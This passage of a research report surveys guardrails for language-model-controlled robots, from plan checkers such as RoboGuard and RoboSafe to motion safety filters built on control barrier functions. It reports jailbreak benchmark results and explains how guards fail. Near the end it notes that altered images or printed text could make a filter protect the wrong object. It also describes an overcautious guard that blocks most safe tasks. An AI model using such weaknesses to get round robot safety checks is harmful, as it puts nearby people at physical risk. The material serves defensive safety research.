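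Written reasoning makes these errors less common. On maps of an office building, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of trials when the model reasoned before writing the constraints, and in 12.8% when it wrote them immediately. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had no effect when the model reasoned first, but increased the failure rate to 25.7% when it didn't. The automaton enforced the constraints correctly in all these tests, so the extra failures came from the constraints.

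Long instructions cause further problems. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on instructions that mixed safe and unsafe tasks, and found that its constraints could be incomplete or incorrect. In one case, RoboGuard allowed a robot to leave an oven on with its door open.

An independent test of RoboGuard found much weaker protection than the original test did. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82.1% of cases. The harmful result occurred in 23.9% of cases with RoboGuard, compared with 47.7% without a guardrail.

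RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of cases, so its interventions cannot explain the whole 24-point drop. Some of the drop may come from differences between runs. The household tasks involved fires, electric shocks and poisoning, whereas the original robot could only move around and inspect things, so the 2.3% figure may not apply to other robots and tasks.

### How RoboSafe uses the camera image

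RoboGuard checks a plan against a text map. *RoboSafe* (2025) is designed for agents controlled by vision-language models, and checks each action just before the robot performs it. Whether an action is safe can depend on the situation. Turning on a microwave, for example, is safe if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork.

RoboSafe's guard model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM. Its forward check looks for danger in the next action.

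1. The guard model lists the objects in the camera image and relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp.
2. Software retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of past actions. The similarity of the action counts for 60% of the score and the similarity of the situation for 40%.
3. The guard model uses these cases to reason about the action, then writes one or more conditions as code. One condition might test whether the robot is holding a knife.
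4. A Python interpreter evaluates the conditions. If any of them indicates danger, RoboSafe blocks the action.

The backward check looks for mistakes in the order of actions. At the start of a task, the guard model reads the instruction and writes rules about which steps must come before or after others. The robot might have to remove the fork before turning on the microwave, or turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing step and then lets the robot continue its original task.

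The researchers tested RoboSafe on three GPT-4o agents in the same household simulator that Wang and colleagues used. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge each action, and AgentSpec, which uses human-written rules. The results are averages across the three agents.

| | No guardrail | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks carried out | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
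| Safe tasks completed | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe stopped almost as many harmful tasks as RoboSafe but made the agents nearly useless for ordinary work. RoboSafe lowered the agents' performance on safe tasks by about seven percentage points. It also more than tripled the share of long tasks with a safe plan, but almost two thirds of long tasks still had no safe plan.

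RoboSafe also cut the success rate of a set of misleading requests from 86.9% without a guardrail to 5.2%. Its guard model reads the user's instruction, unlike RoboGuard's shielded model. The researchers attribute the drop to basing RoboSafe's reasoning on the scene and the robot's past actions. They did not use adaptive attacks, and they leave tests against new kinds of attack to future work.

The Python interpreter provides a guarantee similar to that of RoboGuard's automaton, with the same weakness. It evaluates each condition correctly, but if the VLM does not detect the fork, the condition is false and the microwave turns on. A guard can also miss a hazard outside the camera's view. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model for robots, gives the example of a lit stove.

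Adding an image can make a guard model worse. Wang and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 Vision check the user's instruction before the robot made a plan. The harmful result occurred in 20.1% of cases when the guard read only text and in 28.6% when it also received the camera image. For EMBGuard, the rate rose from 19.7% to 32.4%. The researchers suggest that simply combining the two inputs can dilute the signs of danger in the text. RoboSafe first turns the image into a list of objects, so it may not have this problem.

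RoboSafe's reported running time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guardrail. The researchers define this as the time taken to verify and carry out the action, but it is unclear whether it includes the guard model's reasoning, which would normally take much longer than 0.02 seconds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, guardrails that used language models for their checks were the slowest.

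### Replacing an unsafe plan

When a plan fails the check, a checker can reject the whole task or look for a safe way to do it. RoboGuard is designed to respect the user's wishes as far as the constraints allow, but its published algorithm returns either the whole original plan or just the safety constraints. A constraint such as G(¬goto(person_1)) doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, and a robot that stands still satisfies it.

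Another approach is to report the violation to the planner and ask for a new plan, as Wang and colleagues describe. This can save the useful part of a task, but it takes time, and the planner may still produce an unsafe plan after several attempts.

Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph for instructions that contain both safe and unsafe parts, such as an instruction to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. If the robot simply refused, it would not do the safe part, which is moving the oven mitt.

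1. A language model divides the instruction into parts and removes those with a harmful purpose. It also looks for parts that are safe separately but dangerous together.
2. It turns the remaining parts into a goal and checks that the goal is safe.
3. For each relevant safety rule, a planner writes a plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule. A judge checks the plan and returns any problems.
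4. RuleGraph combines the plans in stages until one plan satisfies all the rules.

RuleGraph's judge never receives the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the decision. On 97 long instructions, no attack succeeded and the system completed 83.5% of the tasks. RuleGraph's rules are in plain language and a model decides whether a plan follows them, so it lacks RoboGuard's formal guarantee that the final plan satisfies every constraint.

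### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing a plan is safest before the robot starts moving. RoboSafe was also tested on a small robot arm given two dangerous tasks, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden block onto a figure lying below. It stopped the arm both times, but only after the arm had picked up the object. The arm holds objects with a pump, so an emergency stop that also turned off the pump could make it drop the block.

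The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that has to abandon a movement while carrying a mug. It could put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. It must then check that the mug is stable and the area is clear before continuing.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that asking a person for help can cause delays. A car heading for an obstacle may not have time to wait for an answer.

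Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, propose a guardrail that takes over and steers the system to safety. Their system, ReGuard, has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to trouble and a fallback policy that supplies a safer one. It starts from a safety margin, ℓ, such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle. A negative margin means a collision. The value of a situation s is:

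V(s) = max over all policies of [min over all future times of ℓ]

The minimum is the closest the car comes to an obstacle under one way of driving. The maximum is the largest this distance can be across all ways of driving. If V is negative, a collision is unavoidable.

Suppose an AI driver is about to continue straight. If it does so for one more step, even the best steering afterwards will leave a margin of −0.5 metres, whereas turning left now can keep a margin of 1.5 metres. ReGuard therefore replaces "straight" with "left", even though continuing straight would not cause a collision in the next step.

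ReGuard learns to estimate these values by trial and error in a simulator. Pandya and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to do this from text descriptions of the car's position and the obstacles around it. They first tested how well different models could steer the car to safety.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
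| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| A similar guardrail with exact information about the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the general-purpose models, but its 18.8% failure rate is far too high for a real car. Its monitor also detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well the fallback policy could recover.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three AI drivers and compared it with a Llama Guard-style classifier that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The classifier had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the car could crash, but it did not help the cars reach their goals. Adding a fallback policy made little difference, since the classifier looked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers, probably because it learned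 its monitor and fallback policy together.

In a second experiment, an AI shopping agent had to bring a basket under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, the same as GPT-4o, while the model it was built from succeeded with five. In one example, a larger Llama model removed cheap items first and checked out with a basket worth $118.98. ReGuard brought the same basket down to $40.94.

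The third experiment used ReGuard to advise a simulated human driver. Intervening when the driver was about to do something dangerous reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct direction, so this experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver rather than whether it could choose a safe action.

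All three experiments were simulations. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and researchers have to retrain ReGuard if the definition of harm changes. A RoboGuard designer can change a rule by rewriting a sentence, but RoboGuard's temporal logic is poorly suited to dangers that depend on speed or braking distance. Those dangers require a controller that checks individual movements.

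## Can a motion safety filter prevent collisions whatever the model commands?

A robot can follow an approved plan and still knock over a glass with its forearm. A safety filter works at a lower level than a plan checker. Many times a second, it tests the model's next movement command against a safety condition and changes the command if it would break that condition.

### The Simplex architecture

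Engineers used this idea long before language models controlled robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then took control, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

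The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001. A decision module switches between a complex controller that works well but that nobody can prove is safe, and a simple one that works less well but that engineers can verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

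*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a rule for switching between a complex controller and a simple one. The decision module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more moment and the simple controller then took over. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the complex controller continues; otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately. If the machine starts in a state from which the simple controller can recover, this rule keeps it in such a state. The guarantee depends on the simple controller and the decision module running correctly, so a crash in the model's software must not stop either of them.

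*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the complex controller can resume once the machine is safe and stable. Each switch still interrupts the task, whereas a control barrier function allows smaller corrections.

### How a control barrier function limits speed

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. π0.5, the model in most of the tests below, produces ten small gripper movements at a time. Unlike `goto(doorway)`, these commands are only speeds and directions, so a filter has to work out which are dangerous.

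It starts with a safety margin, h, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If a robot must stay 0.3 metres from an obstacle, h is the distance to the obstacle minus 0.3. The filter permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The closer the margin is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it must not shrink at all. The margin is called a control barrier function if the robot always has a command that meets this condition.

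At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command u that is closest to the model's command:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If the model's command already satisfies the condition, the robot executes it unchanged.

Suppose the obstacle is 0.5 metres away and α is 2 per second. The margin h is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 metres. A robot approaching at speed v reduces the margin at the same speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second. This limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the model commands 1.0 metres per second at this distance, the filter reduces it to 0.4.

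| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always moves at the limit, its margin after t seconds is 0.2 × e^(−2t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With α at 10, the limit at 0.5 metres would be 2 metres per second.

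The condition restricts only movement towards the obstacle. If the model commands 1.0 metre per second forwards and 0.5 sideways, the filter can keep the sideways part and reduce only the forward part, so the robot may be able to go round the obstacle instead of stopping.

The filter depends on an accurate distance measurement. If the sensor reads 0.7 metres when the obstacle is 0.5 metres away, the filter calculates a margin of 0.4 metres and allows 0.8 metres per second, twice the safe limit. If this 0.2-metre error persists, the robot can come within 0.1 metres of the obstacle instead of 0.3. If the sensor always overestimates the distance by more than 0.3 metres, the robot could hit the obstacle while the filter still calculates a positive margin.

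A moving obstacle also changes the limit. If it approaches the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the robot may approach it at no more than 0.1. If it approaches at 0.6, the robot must back away at 0.2 or more. A robot with a wall behind it may then have no permitted command.

### How AEGIS finds the hazard

On a cluttered table, the filter also needs to identify which object to avoid and estimate how much space it takes up. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter that does both using camera images and depth measurements.

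1. **Name.** A VLM receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. **Locate.** An object detector finds that object in the picture and draws a box around it. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into a cloud of points in space.
3. **Enclose.** Software removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
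4. **Filter.** The margin h comes from the distance between the two ellipsoids. The filter finds the closest permitted command in about 0.4 milliseconds.

The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built with 32 simulated scenes and 1,600 trials. Each scene has an obstacle near the target object or in the arm's path. AEGIS avoided the obstacle in 68.9% of trials, compared with 17.1% for π0.5 without a filter. It also raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, because knocking things over often makes the robot fail its task.

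Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the two ellipsoids fully enclose them. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. AEGIS sometimes selected the wrong object, misjudged its position or removed points that belonged to it. The clean-up in step 3 always discards the farthest 20% of points, which can cut off part of a long object such as a bottle. AEGIS also covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit something.

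### Covering more of the arm and following moving hazards

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, September 2026) extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each has its own margin, and the filter looks for one command that satisfies all five conditions. Software also tracks the hazard in the camera images and moves the hazard's ellipsoid about four times a second.

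Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the filter in simulation under six conditions, including a hazard that circles, one that moves back and forth, and one that moves away and stops.

| Average over six conditions | No filter | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Trials with a collision and recorded contact with the robot | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Tasks completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
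| Tasks completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The collision rate includes any disturbance that moves the hazard more than 1 millimetre, so it is higher than the contact rate. It falls from 62.1% to 28.5% when the one condition of six in which the hazard stays still is excluded.

The researchers then tested the filter on a small physical arm with four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered trials and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. It completed the placement in 11 filtered trials and 13 unfiltered ones. These counts give only a rough idea of the effect, because there were so few trials and a person moved the hazard by hand.

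With still hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. When the hazard moves, tracking it matters. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. A filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it had collisions in 70.8% of trials, hardly better than the 76.3% without a filter. Their own filter, which updates the position at every step, reduced the collision rate to 26.9%.

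### VLPSA and why the scores cannot be ranked

Ellipsoids fit many objects poorly, and AEGIS protects against only one object at a time. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a map that divides the space around the robot into small cubes and marks each as occupied or free. It then solves Poisson's equation to calculate a margin that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter applies the condition at hundreds of points over the whole arm and any object it is holding.

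On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% and task completion from 49.1% to 55.5%. Much of the gain in avoidance came from protecting the held object, without which avoidance was only 76.7%. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS in the same test, it had about three times as many collisions as VLPSA. But AEGIS completed 54.4% of tasks without a collision and VLPSA 52.1%, a difference within the margin of error. VLPSA left more tasks unfinished, for example when the filter blocked contact with an object the model was trying to pick up.

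This table gives the share of trials without a collision. VLPSA's 91.2% and the multi-link filter's 72.7% with moving hazards (100 − 27.27) come from tests that are too different to compare.

| Test | Hazards | No filter | AEGIS | The study's new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 17.1% | 68.9% | – |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Still | 16.6% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 34.4% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
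| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |

Without a filter, the arm in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests avoided the hazard about twice as often when the hazard moved as when it stayed still. The moving-hazard test uses fewer scenes, and in three of its conditions the hazard moves away from its starting position and stops, which may take it out of the arm's path. A test with a moving hazard is therefore not simply a harder version of one with a still hazard.

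Even the tests with still hazards use different rules, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Wilkinson and colleagues told the filters which object was the obstacle, so AEGIS could not choose the wrong one. They also ran the controllers 100 times a second instead of 20, and did not count contacts in which the visible surfaces never touched.

Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated VLPSA on a physical arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm twice moved a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the margin stayed positive throughout. The paper does not report a collision rate for the physical arm.

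### When corrections confuse the model

A filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training. Hu and colleagues observed robots that avoided the obstacle but ended up unusually high above the table and could not resume the task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, the share of trials in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. π0.5 plans ten movements at a time, so it cannot react to a correction until it plans the next ten.

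One remedy is to train the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) does. This gives the model more experience of the places a filter might push the robot to.

Another approach is to correct the movements while the model is still generating them. π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines them into ten movements over several rounds. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes software that predicts the gripper's path after each round and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. The model then continues from the corrected path. The arm can start to turn while the obstacle is still some distance away, whereas a filter that checks only the next movement may react late, send the arm on a long detour or leave it stuck.

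This method avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO trials and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On long tasks, completion rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. But the simulator gave this method the exact position of each obstacle. The AEGIS scores match those Hu and colleagues published for a system that had to find the obstacles itself, so some of the improvement may come from better information about where the obstacles were.

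### What is lost when hazards must be inferred from images

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of perception in a condition where the hazard moved 30 centimetres. Collisions occurred in 46.0% of trials without a filter, 22.4% when the filter estimated the hazard's shape and motion from cameras with depth measurements, and 18.4% when it was given their exact values. Perception therefore accounted for only a small part of the collisions that remained with the filter in this test.

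The average does not reflect a rarer and more serious mistake. In six of 624 trials, the VLM misnamed the hazard and the filter protected a different object.

Losses can be much larger for a learned filter that uses ordinary colour images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) tested filters that follow a safety rule in plain language, such as "avoid the milk box". Like ReGuard, these filters learn by trial and error in a simulator to estimate whether an action will lead to trouble. The study trained a separate filter for each object and a general filter that takes the rule as input, then tested both types with exact object positions and with images from two cameras, in 50 scenes per task.

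| Task and filter | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, exact positions | Collisions, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table, separate filters | 84% | 18% | 58% |
| Wiping a table, general filter | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Moving a block, separate filters | 76% | 48% | 56% |
| Moving a block, general filter | 76% | 46% | 46% |

In the last row, images did not increase collisions, but the robot completed 40% of the tasks instead of 60%. The wiping filters also disrupted the task, cutting the share of dirt the robot wiped from 62% to 15% or less.

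Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the image-based filters may lose spatial detail when they average image information into a single list of numbers. However, collision rates were still 46% to 48% with exact positions, so better vision alone would not make most of these filters reliable. The general filter also did worse with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test, the robot moved straight towards the forbidden object. When the task was to move a block, collisions rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with unfamiliar ones.

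A VLM is not yet a good substitute for measured distances either. The researchers showed eleven models 500 images and asked whether the robot had broken a stated rule. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the violations, and several models answered "safe" almost every time. The researchers therefore trained their filters with distances from the simulator.

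Image-only filters may work better when the place is familiar. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters using only ordinary camera images reduced collisions for navigating robots, in simulation and in the real world. It leaves filters for unfamiliar places to future work.

### What the guarantee assumes

A control barrier function mathematically guarantees that the margin never becomes negative if it starts above zero and every movement satisfies the condition. Whether this keeps a real robot from hitting anything depends on several assumptions.

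A filter can guarantee that there are no collisions only if the geometry is exact or the filter's shapes are large enough to cover any error. It cannot protect an object that its cameras have not detected. VLPSA's guarantee also fails if a held object slips too far in the gripper, because the protected points are then in the wrong place.

The robot must start in a safe state, meaning one from which it can still avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. The worked example above avoids this problem by assuming that the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavy arm, the margin must also account for stopping distance.

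A filter can prevent collisions only if the robot carries out each command accurately and the filter keeps up with changes around the robot. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulation, the hazard moves at 5 centimetres a second, so it can travel more than a centimetre between updates. The filter's condition does not include the hazard's speed. The two researchers therefore present the fall in collisions as a test result, not a guarantee.

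Finally, a permitted command must exist. Two hazards on opposite sides of the arm can leave no movement that satisfies every condition, and a fast hazard may require the robot to retreat faster than its motors allow. When Agarwal and Raghunathan's program has no solution, it fails open, executing the model's original command and recording the event.

Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, although a moving hazard can still hit a stationary arm. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option. The system sends the model a list of the conditions its command would break, and the model generates a new command. If that also fails, a simple controller supplies an action that engineers have already verified as safe. The paper proves that the result is always safe if the machine starts in a state where such an action exists and each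 action leads to another such state.

A filter may also depend on the model more than it appears to. AEGIS relies on a VLM to name the hazard, so printed text or an altered image might make it protect the wrong object. Park and colleagues' filter uses the VLA model's attention to identify the object the model is reaching for, and stops treating that object as an obstacle. If an attack made the model reach for the wrong object, the filter might not stop it. None of these studies tested attacks on the cameras or models.

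VLPSA does not need a name for each obstacle, which removes one way to deceive it. But the arm has to touch some objects, so on the physical robot the software draws a box around each target and clears that space from the map. If someone reached into the box, their hand could disappear from the map too.
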